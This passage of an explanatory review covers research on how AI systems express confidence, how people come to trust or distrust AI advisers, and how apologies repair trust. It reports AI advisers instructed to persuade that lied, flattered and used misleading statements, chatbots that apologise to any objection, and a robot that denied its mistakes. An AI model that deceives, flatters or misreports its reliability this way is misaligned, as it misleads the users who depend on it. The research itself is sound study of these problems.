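| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Without special instructions, most of these models used wording that gave little indication of whether an answer was right. A one-line request changed this a lot for some models but hardly at all for GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the comparison, so a model that knows more does not automatically hedge better. Refusals count as zero confidence in the AUROC figures, so part of the improvement may come from models declining more questions rather than hedging better.

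Few users will think to make this request, so Tao and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge by default. They sampled ten answers to each training question, measured how closely the answers agreed in meaning, and taught the model to match its wording to the level of agreement. On one set of questions not used in training, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.73, and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. On the harder set that supplied the training questions, AUROC rose only from 0.48 to 0.58.

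Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that commercial models varied just as widely. Across the five they analyzed, calibration errors reached 44 percent, and the relationship between how confident the wording was and whether the answer was correct ranged from perfect to inverse. They also describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from extracts. It was wrong 67 percent of the time, hedged 7.5 percent of its responses and never declined to answer.

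### A private code

All these tests measure a model's words against what people take them to mean. A model might instead use words consistently in its own way. If it always wrote "perhaps" when it was 80 percent sure, it would mislead new readers, but a regular user could learn the habit, or software could translate the word.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for such a code in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to hedge when uncertain. They estimated a model's internal confidence in each sentence by generating more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted that sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase.

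Within one set of questions, the average internal confidence behind a phrase predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with that phrase fairly well. It was off by 8 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same average was off by 12 to 29 points on a different kind of question. A user who learned what "probably" means in a model's answers about history would therefore have to learn it again for medicine.

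The averages for different phrases were also close together, even though the models' internal confidence ranged from almost none to complete. Most models seemed to keep their phrases in a stable order from task to task when Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases. When they left it out, the average rank correlation between tasks, where 1 means an identical order, fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

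For most of the models, then, only the presence of a hedge was a dependable signal. Readers could reasonably treat any hedge as a mild warning and ignore the difference between "perhaps" and "I think". Larger models used each phrase more consistently but didn't distinguish between phrases any better.

This kind of internal confidence also measures only consistency. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times counts as fully confident, so perfectly faithful wording would still present the error as certain.

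### From the internal signal to the sentence

A model's wording could improve if it more closely reflected the model's computations. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four sources of confidence in small and medium-sized open models. On multiple-choice questions in seven languages, token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, then hedges, and finally stated percentages. The models lost some calibration whenever they had to put their confidence into words or figures.

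This seems to contradict the puzzle results, where GPT-4.1's token probabilities were much too high and asking the model for its confidence helped. The tasks may explain part of the difference. With four lettered options, the probability of the next token is close to a direct measure of the model's belief in an answer. When Terranova and colleagues removed the options and had some of the models write freely, token probabilities did worse than hedges (an ECE of 0.54 compared with 0.49), because they partly measured how fluent the text was. Training may also explain some of it, since instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, generally made token probabilities worse calibrated and stated confidence better calibrated.

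*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models already contain a signal of how likely they are to be accurate, but their stated confidence doesn't use it. The researchers read this signal while the model was running and adjusted the model's output to match, which improved calibration four- to sevenfold. The method requires access to the model's inner workings, so the model's developer could use it, but a company that rents the model usually couldn't.

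An outside company could rewrite the answer after the model produces it, replacing a confident phrase with a hedge or the reverse. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reports that this gave better-calibrated wording than prompting did. As in the puzzle study, the hedges can be no better than the confidence score that decides where they go. The most robust score in that work came from generating several answers to each question and comparing them, which multiplies the computation needed for every reply.

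### Guessing and declining

An agent that is unsure can also decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by a company that benchmarks AI models, covers factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is a guessing rate, the share of the questions a model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part:

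guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

In late 2026, the guessing rate varied widely between leading models. Two of Google's, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, had the lowest, at 4 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67. So of the 21 questions in every 100 that it didn't get right, it answered about 12 wrongly, a guessing rate of about 57 percent.

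The rate can also change quickly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut it from 92 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent in GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. (That was on an earlier version of the test with easier questions, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the others.)

The guessing rate is closer to a measure of general caution than of a model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so it has to be read alongside accuracy. A model that declined every question would score a perfect zero, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had the third-lowest rate, 8 percent. The test also has no category for a hedged guess, which many users would find more helpful than a bare wrong answer or a refusal.

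Hedging gets harder as models improve, because there are fewer errors to find among more right answers. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 of every 100 questions correctly and 12 wrongly. If it hedged as well as GPT-5.5 would have in the puzzle, flagging 68 percent of errors and 41 percent of right answers, it would hedge about 8 wrong answers and 32 right ones. Only one hedged answer in five would be wrong, whereas nearly half of the hedged placements in the puzzle would have been. A user who rejected every hedged answer would lose four right answers for each error avoided.

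## Advisers that are always right or always wrong

If an assistant doesn't reliably hedge its errors, people might still learn from experience how often it is right. Jones and colleagues tested in four experiments whether people do this and whether they need to learn the correct answers first.

### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves when the car it is in accelerates (forwards). The questions were hard enough that students in the first experiment got 49 percent right, about the same as guessing.

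Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes at a time, and answered each one again. The adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth. Both models are old now. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. A helpful adviser argued for the correct answer in all four, a mixed one in two, and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did.

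The table gives the share of participants who switched in the first three experiments. For the first 251 participants, the fifth question was one they had been unsure about, and the adviser was right about half the time. For the other 420, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the adviser was always wrong and switching was always a mistake.

| Fifth question | Learned the correct answers | Helpful adviser | Mixed adviser | Unhelpful adviser |
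|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| Confident and right, one-line hint only | Yes | 25% | not tested | 6% |
| Confident and right, one-line hint only | No | 19% | not tested | 16% |

People relied much more on the helpful adviser than on the unhelpful one when they received feedback. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The evidence from the confident participants is stronger, because the researchers assigned feedback at random in that experiment but ran the first two experiments at different times.

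Feedback did not make people very cautious. On questions they were unsure about, 61 percent switched to the answer of an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40 percent would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were. These participants rated their likelihood of following the adviser in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7. People were easy to persuade even though the instructions had warned them that the adviser might not always be correct. Every group received this warning, so its effect is unknown.

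Trust mostly started high and fell when people saw errors. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded 83 percent of the participants who disagreed with them. After four correct answers the figure was 90 percent, not a significant rise. In a fairer comparison, where the adviser's first position was right or wrong at random, the figure rose from 74 to 90 percent (p = 0.04), so a good record probably adds some trust.

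That extra trust can lead people to accept wrong answers. The 67 percent who followed the helpful adviser in the third experiment gave up correct answers they had been about 95 percent sure of, because an adviser with a perfect record argued for the wrong one. A track record can help people decide how much to rely on an adviser overall, but it doesn't help them spot the particular answer that a good adviser gets wrong. Four conversations are also a small sample. An assistant that is right 70 percent of the time will get four answers in a row right about a quarter of the time.

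### One-line hints and human advisers

In the third experiment, half the participants saw only a one-line hint, "The correct answer is:" followed by the adviser's answer, instead of having a conversation. In the last round, hints persuaded 17 percent of people and conversations persuaded 42 percent. The adviser was always wrong in that round, so the additional 25 percentage points were all errors.

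Feedback also made people rely more on helpful hints than on unhelpful ones, and the planned test found no significant difference in the size of this effect between hints and conversations. Jones and colleagues think people may simply have learned whether a source's answers tended to be right, as they would with any other signal. The conversation then made the adviser more persuasive regardless of its record.

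The fourth experiment replaced some of the AI advisers with people. The researchers assigned these people positions at random, so they argued against their own original answer about half the time. Participants weren't told whether their adviser was a person, but 94 percent of those with an AI guessed correctly. All participants learned the correct answers. Participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83 percent of conversations and with the human in 65 percent, including conversations where they already agreed with their adviser at the start.

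AI advisers also gained more than human advisers from a good record. In the last conversation, AI advisers that had always been right persuaded 90 percent of people, compared with 55 percent for those that had been right half the time. The figures for human advisers were 51 and 45 percent, and the difference was not significant.

One possible reason is that people often gave bad explanations for right answers. Human advisers arguing for the correct answer made false statements, such as "the helium in the balloon makes it defy gravity", in 35 percent of conversations, compared with 5 percent for AI advisers. Participants noticed that the helpful human advisers had seldom been wrong, but did not rate them as significantly more reliable for it. Wording may therefore affect whether people give an adviser credit for its record, but the human and AI advisers differed in too many ways for this experiment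 to show that.

### When the truth had an advantage

Jones and colleagues tested whether arguments for wrong answers are easier to see through than arguments for right ones. They pooled 677 conversations in which an AI adviser disagreed with the participant and its past record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. The adviser persuaded 81 percent of people when it was right and 71 percent when it was wrong.

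This advantage depended on how confident people were in their original answers. In the researchers' statistical model, it was about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50 percent confident and 17 points for those who had been 90 percent confident. A false argument was therefore about as convincing as a true one to people who were unsure. Nearly all the difference came from people who were confident and right, and so had some knowledge to help them resist a false argument. Most people consult a chatbot when they are unsure, and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy anyway, since participants were wrong on 45 percent of the answers they had given with at least 90 percent confidence.

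The advantage also required an explanation. In the first four rounds of the third experiment, people who got no feedback and disagreed with the adviser accepted 81 percent of its right answers and 48 percent of its wrong ones after a conversation. With hints, they accepted 25 percent of the right answers and 32 percent of the wrong ones. Conversation therefore helped people who started with firm views tell right answers from wrong ones, perhaps because it gave them claims to check against what they knew.

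But people who resisted the unhelpful adviser's false arguments did not go on to trust it less. In the last round without feedback, they relied on it as much as others relied on the helpful one. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

Human advisers were more convincing when they were right. In the last conversation of the fourth experiment, they persuaded 65 percent of people with true claims and 33 percent with false ones, compared with 78 and 63 percent for AI advisers. The gap was widest, at 74 and 26 percent, when human advisers had to argue against their own original answer, perhaps because people find it hard to defend something they believe is false. The difference between human and AI advisers was not statistically significant, but it is a reason not to assume that a chatbot's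 weak arguments will sound weak.

### Flattery

Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the strategies in all 3,563 conversations. The odds that an AI adviser would persuade someone who disagreed were 1.55 times as high when it used flattery, such as "you're really sharp", and 2.49 times as high when the flattery came in its opening message. If an adviser would otherwise persuade 70 percent of people, these ratios correspond to about 78 and 85 percent.

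The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the success. An adviser might compliment people who already seem to be changing their minds. The result for opening messages makes this explanation less likely, because it controls for the length of the participant's first message and whether it expressed disagreement. Flattery is not necessary for persuasion. GPT-5 flattered people in 8 percent of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40 percent of comparable ones, yet GPT-5 was very persuasive.

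If flattery does raise trust, it works like Ann's general warning in reverse, since a compliment to the user contains no information about whether the answer is right. Calculations were more informative, because AI advisers gave them more often when their answers were right. But calculations were not associated with success, so participants seem to have made little use of them.

Advisers also succeeded more often when they made misleading statements (an odds ratio of 1.51), and less often when they appealed to authority or used phrases like "I see why you'd think that, but". The links with failure were no longer significant when the researchers analysed the strategies together, so advisers may have used those two strategies on people who were already resisting.

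### Advisers that were not allowed to doubt

The prompt instructed the AI advisers to win people over. It allowed them to lie, told them to build rapport, and forbade them to change the answer they were defending. The experiments therefore show how people respond to determined one-sided argument. They didn't test honest hedges, so they aren't evidence that such hedges fail.

Older research on human advisers suggests that expressions of doubt could have helped. Jones and colleagues cite a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Those advisers estimated the dates of historical events and gave a range for each. An adviser who dates the US constitution between 1100 and 2020, for example, clearly doesn't know when it was written. The AI advisers gave no such ranges, and a choice between two options leaves less room for an absurd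 guess.

The design also made agreement useless as a clue to whether the adviser was reliable. People tend to trust advisers who confidently agree with them, which works reasonably well if their own answers are mostly right. Here the participants were wrong on half of the first four questions, and the adviser disagreed with them on half. People might judge an assistant better on subjects they know well.

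There is some evidence of what happens when an AI adviser does admit a problem, because some disobeyed their instructions. They abandoned their position in 119 conversations, and in 118 of those they had been defending a wrong answer. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10. Advisers told to argue that the jar was half full on day 5 gave up 54 percent of the time. (The right answer is day 9.)

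When the adviser gave up its position, only 8 percent of people who had disagreed with it switched to that position, compared with 71 percent otherwise. Advisers almost never gave up a correct position, but they gave up only 8 percent of their wrong ones. The wording can't fully explain the lower switching rate, since advisers often gave up because the participant was resisting. But about a fifth of the time they gave up in their first message, and in 14 cases they corrected someone who had already agreed with the wrong answer.

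An AI's wrong answers can be convincing even when nobody has told it to persuade. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and told the model only to answer briefly. In the first of five studies, people declined to answer 36 percent of the questions without AI and 6 percent when they could consult it. Across the three later studies, among people with no money at stake, access to AI cut correct answers from 27.5 to 9.2 percent. In the one study that measured confidence, it rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 with access to AI.

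Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, which may have made them easier to persuade. In one of Marcoccia and colleagues' studies, people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. With this incentive, they consulted the AI slightly less, and those with access to it got 17 percent of answers right instead of 10 percent. People without AI got 33 percent right under the same incentive. The lack of payment for accuracy therefore probably explains some of the reliance on bad advisers, but not most of it.

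### Stated confidence and observed accuracy

An agent's claims about its own reliability may also matter less once people can see its record. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested this with accuracy figures shown on a screen. In the first experiment, 1,994 people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. Most also read that the model had been 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent accurate in earlier tests. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had got 80 percent of the first 20 predictions right.

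Stated accuracy explained 6.1 percent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction before this feedback, and 1.4 percent afterwards. In a second experiment, whether the model claimed 60 or 90 percent accuracy no longer made a detectable difference once people had seen it get only 55 percent right. The claim still mattered when the observed accuracy was 100 percent. In a third experiment, observed accuracy affected how much people relied on the model whether its stated accuracy was 50 or 90 percent.

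*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) added a confidence score to each prediction in the same task. Before any feedback, high scores made people believe that the predictions were more likely to be right, by about 7 percentage points in one comparison, but did not reliably make people follow them more often. Observed accuracy had a larger effect on what people did. The study compared models that were highly confident about everything with models that were less confident about everything, so it is closer to a test of a confident manner than of hedging on particular answers.

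They also warn that people may rely too heavily on a short record. A model that is right 80 percent of the time will usually get between 13 and 19 of 20 predictions right, so 20 results give a user only a rough idea of its reliability.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can use feedback to learn what an AI's confidence means. In each of 50 rounds, 200 participants saw an AI's guess about which colour of dot was most common, along with its confidence. They judged whether the guess was right and immediately found out if it was. The colours were equally common and the AI was right half the time, so only the confidence score could help participants judge its guesses.

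One group, who had an overconfident AI, accepted 62 percent of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds. In the last ten, they accepted 19 percent of the wrong answers and 92 percent of the right ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.3. They had learned to discount the AI's confidence while still using it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Another group had an AI that was more likely to be wrong when it was more confident, and 44 percent of them failed to learn the pattern.

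In this experiment, the AI's confidence varied with its accuracy, and feedback let people learn how the two were related, so it did more than raise or lower their overall reliance. The advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments defended every answer as forcefully as they could, so participants could not learn to judge the advisers' accuracy from their confidence. A chatbot's hedges would become more useful with experience only if they varied with its errors and users found out which answers were wrong.

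Chatbot users would learn more slowly than these participants. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that someone using them perfectly would have judged 97 percent of the guesses correctly. Real models' hedges are much less informative, and Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a phrase can vary with the kind of question. Li and Steyvers also expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing, as it often is for people who ask a chatbot about something they don't know.

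## Apologies, explanations and promises after an error

When a user finds out that an answer was wrong, the agent can apologise, explain what happened or promise to do better. Experiments on these repairs mostly measure whether trust goes back up, but a user might trust the agent's honesty and goodwill again while still doubting its competence. The user might also regain confidence in its competence even though it performs no better than before.

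### Which failures cost the most trust

In *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023) collected 199 failures from 107 users of voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and sorted them into 12 kinds. Another 268 people read one example of each kind and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they would be in the assistant's ability to respond accurately, its benevolence (that its design aims to satisfy users' commands) and its integrity (that it won't harm users). The table shows six of the 12 kinds of failure.

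| What the assistant did | Ability | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Took an ambiguous request the wrong way | 62.6 | 67.9 |
| Woke up when nobody had called it | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Gave wrong information | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| Misheard a word | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Failed to respond when called | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Went on listening after the request had ended | 38.5 | 47.0 |

People were forgiving about ambiguous requests, for which users tended to blame themselves, and hardest on assistants that wasted their time. Wrong information, the usual fault of a chatbot, did only middling damage to belief in ability. In one example, an assistant said a restaurant was open until 1 a.m., and the user drove there to find that it had closed at 11:30. But wrong information produced the lowest integrity rating of all 12 failures, 53.6. (Participants gave no ratings before the failures, so these figures rank the failures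 without showing how much trust each one cost.)

Baughan and colleagues also interviewed 12 users. Many had stopped using their assistant for the task it failed at, kept using it for easy tasks such as playing music, and later tried the harder task again. One still asked for songs but was wary of requesting musicians whose names the assistant might mishear. That user's trust was well calibrated, because they doubted only the requests likely to go wrong. Rebuilding trust through easy tasks is less sensible, since playing ten songs correctly is little evidence that an assistant will text the right person.

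People's belief in the assistant's ability best predicted whether they would trust it with a future task. The weight of this belief in the statistical models was 0.048 for playing a song, 0.064 for texting a colleague and 0.076 for transferring money. The weight of belief in its benevolence fell over the same tasks, from 0.043 to 0.028 to 0.017. These are correlations from separate models, so the comparison is rough. Still, they suggest that an agent that restores only users' belief in its benevolence may get easy requests again but not many important ones.

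### What people want a chatbot to say

For *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot. Participants read three conversations in which a user called Alice pointed out an error, then compared two replies at a time. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An empathic one focused on the trouble the error might have caused Alice, and an explanatory one gave a cause for the error. Every reply then corrected the error in the same words.

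| Error | Cause given in the explanatory apology | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time for a booking | The chatbot hadn't allowed for the time zone | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Suggesting nursing or teaching to a woman who likes problem solving | Stereotypes in the training data | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic beat the other two |
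| Citing an article that doesn't exist | The chatbot generates answers from patterns, without checking them | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Participants preferred explanatory apologies overall, and about half the reasons they gave for choosing them mentioned the explanation. These apologies were less popular when the error was biased career advice, where some participants thought that blaming the training data was an excuse.

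The lack of agreement about the invented article is surprising, because people took that error seriously. They were less willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the invented article than after the wrong booking time (p = 0.002). Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people have no model for such an apology, since humans who make up sources seldom admit it so readily.

The content of the explanations may be another reason. Alice can use an explanation like "I didn't account for the time zone difference" to work out which other answers to check. The explanation that the chatbot generates answers from patterns without verifying them applies to everything it produces, including the replacement article it offered in the next sentence. If Alice took that explanation seriously, she would have to doubt the correction too, so it works like a general disclaimer even though it follows a particular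 error.

The experiment had no condition in which the chatbot corrected itself without apologising. The correction alone, "Your booking is for 6:00 PM New York Time", might have satisfied people just as well. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend testing this, because some participants found the replies too long. Of the people who chose the rote apology, 61 percent said they liked its brevity.

The study also measured preference rather than recovered trust, so it can't show whether people regained belief in the chatbot's competence or goodwill. Few people seem to have chosen with trust in mind. Only 4.5 percent of those who picked an explanatory apology said it seemed more trustworthy, and 2.6 percent of those who picked an empathic one said it built trust.

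In everyday use, a chatbot's apology may not mean it made an error. Ashktorab and colleagues note that chatbots tend to apologise for anything that displeases a user, without pushing back. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI adviser that conceded had almost always been defending a wrong answer, but those advisers had instructions never to concede. A chatbot that concedes whenever a user objects will also apologise for correct answers, and a user who believes those apologies will reject correct answers.

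### How a delivery robot's messages changed trust

The experiment in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* followed trust from one event to the next. In an online simulation of a hospital, 16 people oversaw 60 medicine deliveries each. For every delivery they could send a robot on its own or steer it themselves. The robot succeeded 75 percent of the time when working alone. After a failure it gave one of four messages:

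- a short explanation, such as "I mixed up the room numbers, causing the wrong delivery"
- a long explanation, which also described a remedy, such as "A staff member has cleaned the lens, so this won't happen again"
- an apology with a promise, such as "I'm sorry for the mistake. I'll make sure it doesn't happen again"
- a denial, such as "I didn't make a mistake. No one was there to get the delivery"

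The researchers analysed the choices with a hidden Markov model. This kind of model assumes that a person is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, here high trust and low trust. It estimates from the person's behaviour how likely each event is to move them from one state to the other. After any event:

chance of high trust = (previous chance of high trust × chance that high trust survives) + (previous chance of low trust × chance that low trust rises)

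The first two columns of figures below are the published estimates. The last two give the formula's results for someone who starts with a 30 or an 80 percent chance of being in the high-trust state.

| Event | High trust survives | Low trust rises | Starting from 30% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% | 45% | 84% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% | 29% | 61% |
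| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% | 25% | 66% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% | 23% | 54% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% | 26% | 70% |

The best message depends on the user's initial trust. A long explanation leaves more trust than a denial if the initial chance of high trust was below about 42 percent, and less if it was above. No message in the last two columns raises trust above its starting level. When that chance starts at 30 percent, the long explanation only keeps it from falling, while one successful delivery raises it by half.

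The researchers defined trust as belief that the robot could complete the delivery, so the experiment measured trust in its competence. It did not measure whether people thought the robot was honest, which is unfortunate because one of the four messages was a denial.

These estimates are rough. Sixteen people made 960 choices in total, so even if they had sent the robot every time, they would have seen about 240 failures, or 60 for each message. The chances of 4 and 10 percent must therefore come from a handful of events. The robot gave a message after every failure, so the experiment can't show that any message worked better than silence. The long explanation also offered a remedy, which the short one didn't, so length alone may not account for any difference between them.

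Apologies are hard to compare across experiments. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible components of an apology, including regret, an explanation and a promise, so two studies of "an apology" may have tested quite different messages.

### Competence and goodwill

An apology can restore one part of trust much more than another. The sad-faced apology in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, which recovered 44 percent of the trust lost after a failed delivery, worked unevenly. Ratings of competence had dropped from the 70s to the low 50s out of 100, and they recovered only to the low 60s. Ratings of warmth had dropped to the mid-60s and then rose to the high 70s, above where they had been before anyone worked with the robot. (On the second task, warmth recovered only in part.)

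People liked the robot again but kept many of their doubts about its work, which is mostly sensible. The rise of about ten points in its competence rating is harder to justify, since the robot had done nothing useful since its failure.

*When Robots Say No* mainly concerned goodwill. Its 38 participants played a firefighting game with a robot partner that didn't come when they called it halfway through. One group saw the message "I'm busy." The other read that the robot first had to help someone leave the building, which was true in the game. The robot came to help half a minute later and behaved identically in both groups from then on.

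After the robot's refusal, trust at first fell by similar amounts, from 8.1 to 4.3 out of 10 without the explanation and from 8.0 to 4.7 with it. By the end it had recovered to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it (p = 0.03). People who read the explanation ended up rating the robot higher on integrity and on acting as part of the team than they had before the game, while the others rated it lower on both. The researchers suggest that people felt hurt by the refusal first and took in the explanation later.

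Both groups saw the same later behaviour, so this is better evidence for the effect of words than most of these experiments provide. It has two weaknesses. "I'm busy" is curt enough that it may have lowered trust itself. And on a longer trust questionnaire, given before and after the game, scores fell almost as much with the explanation (5.8 points out of 100) as without it (6.4). The researchers treat the fall without the explanation as significant (p = 0.047) and the fall with it as not (p = 0.09), but that doesn't show that the explanation helped.

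Participants in that game had reason to suspect the robot of neglecting them, but it had made no mistake. The explanation corrected their false belief, so the trust it restored was warranted. A chatbot that declines a request for a good reason is in a similar position, but one that gives a wrong answer has made a real mistake.

*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* studied real errors by a robot arm. Fifty-four people each solved six tangram puzzles with the arm, which failed in three of them by freezing for 15 seconds, putting a piece in the wrong place, or closing its gripper on nothing. The robot reacted differently to each participant's three failures. After one, it carried on without comment, a condition missing from the chatbot and delivery studies. After another, it said "Something might have gone wrong with me", apologised, and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing.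 After the remaining one, it named the fault, apologised and, if there was something to put right, did so.

After the robot misplaced a puzzle piece or failed to grasp one, participants trusted it more if it acknowledged the error than if it stayed silent. Trust did not differ significantly between the vague acknowledgement, "Something might have gone wrong", and the more specific one. The four trust questions measured belief in the robot's competence, asking how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled it seemed. Participants' comments suggest that even the vague message helped because it made clear that the mistake was the robot's and prompted them to look for it. When the robot misplaced a piece without comment, one participant began to think they had misread the puzzle.

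Acknowledging a freeze made no reliable difference. The robot had recovered by itself, many people had taken the pause for processing time, and there was nothing to fix. The robot's acknowledgements were scripted and never came after a correct move. Baughan and colleagues cite a study of voice assistants by Cuadra and colleagues in which correcting an error greatly improved people's opinion of the assistant, while "correcting" something that had been right lowered it. The value of an acknowledgement, like that of a hedge, depends on how well the agent can detect its errors.

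### The second and third error

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, 2023) summarises a series of experiments on repeated errors, including the one with 240 people in which nothing the robot said fully restored trust after three mistakes. Participants worked in a virtual warehouse with a robot that picked out boxes, and they checked each serial number before the box went onto a conveyor belt. Each team had ten boxes to process and lost time and points for a wrong one.

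Participants did not fully regain their belief in the robot's ability or its integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well, and denials did worst. Denials looked much better in the delivery study, perhaps because participants there couldn't check who was at fault, whereas those in the warehouse could see the wrong serial number.

The evidence that apologies wear out is thin. Participants in that experiment rated the robot's trustworthiness only once, after all three errors, so we can't tell whether the first apology worked better than the third. Another experiment in the series measured trust after every error, and the repairs made a significant difference only after the second, so their effect didn't decline steadily. In the tangram experiment, trust fell from 6.7 to 5.7 out of 7 after the first failure and then stayed at about that level through two more. The robot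 completed a whole puzzle without mistakes between failures, and it never gave the same response twice.

Promises are the repair most likely to stop working, because another error shows them to be false. *Oops, I Did It Again* cites one experiment in which a promise to do better raised trust more than a simple explanation did, and the finding that a broken promise lowers trust more than silence. People believe the promise and then hold the robot to it. The drop in trust after a broken promise is healthy in terms of calibration.

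The effect of these messages also seems to depend on the person and the robot. Esterwood reports that apologies, denials and promises made a human-like robot seem to have less integrity than a machine-like one that used the same words. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, describe the results in this field as mixed and suggest that an apology may work better on people who think a robot can feel emotion. In the chatbot study, by contrast, participants who attributed less of a mind to chatbots were more likely to prefer an empathic apology, though preferring an apology may not mean that it restores trust.

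### Trust the agent hasn't earned

An apology doesn't make an agent more reliable, so the trust it restores may be undeserved. Yet recovered trust counts as a success in all these experiments.

The delivery study shows what this can cost, although its researchers don't draw the conclusion. Participants earned 50 points when the robot delivered successfully on its own, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it themselves. With a 75 percent success rate, sending the robot alone was worth on average:

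(0.75 × 50) − (0.25 × 100) = 12.5 points

Steering the robot was worth 30 points. Sending it alone would have been the better choice only if it succeeded at least 87 percent of the time, and its success rate never reached that level, whatever it had promised. On simple deliveries, people in the high-trust state always sent it alone and averaged 12.5 points, while people in the low-trust state sent it alone about half the time and averaged about 21. Messages that kept trust high therefore lowered participants' scores, and denial, which preserved trust best, lowered them most. The points didn't reflect the effort of steering, so a participant who disliked it enough might still have been right to send the robot alone.

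Esterwood reaches a similar conclusion in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), a news release about the warehouse experiment. He says a robot should master a new task before it tries to repair anyone's trust, because he worries that it will otherwise fail again and lose that trust for good. He adds, however, that a robot that improves after a mistake may not get the chance to do better. An apology could help in that case, but only because trust was too low.

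A better reply to the objection is that some repairs give the user information. Esterwood proposes that apologies work by encouraging people to forgive, promises by getting them to forget the past and look ahead, denials by misinforming them, and explanations by informing them. Of the four, only an explanation is supposed to leave the user knowing more about the agent.

Suppose the assistant that reads rental contracts is given 100 figures. It reads 54 of the 60 printed figures correctly and 16 of the 40 handwritten ones, for a total of 70. The user catches a mistake but doesn't know that most of the assistant's errors are in handwritten figures.

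| The user's response | Figures checked | Right figures accepted | Wrong figures accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hears "I'm sorry", feels reassured and accepts everything | 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Grows cautious and checks 40 figures at random | 40 | 42 | 18 | 0 |
| Hears "I often misread handwriting" and checks the 40 handwritten figures | 40 | 54 | 6 | 1.6 |

The second user gets the same result as Ann did after her general warning. The third user does the same amount of checking but accepts a third as many errors. This user also trusts the printed figures again, which is justified because the assistant reads 90 percent of them correctly. An accurate explanation of an error's cause can therefore restore trust in the tasks the agent does reliably without restoring it in the others.

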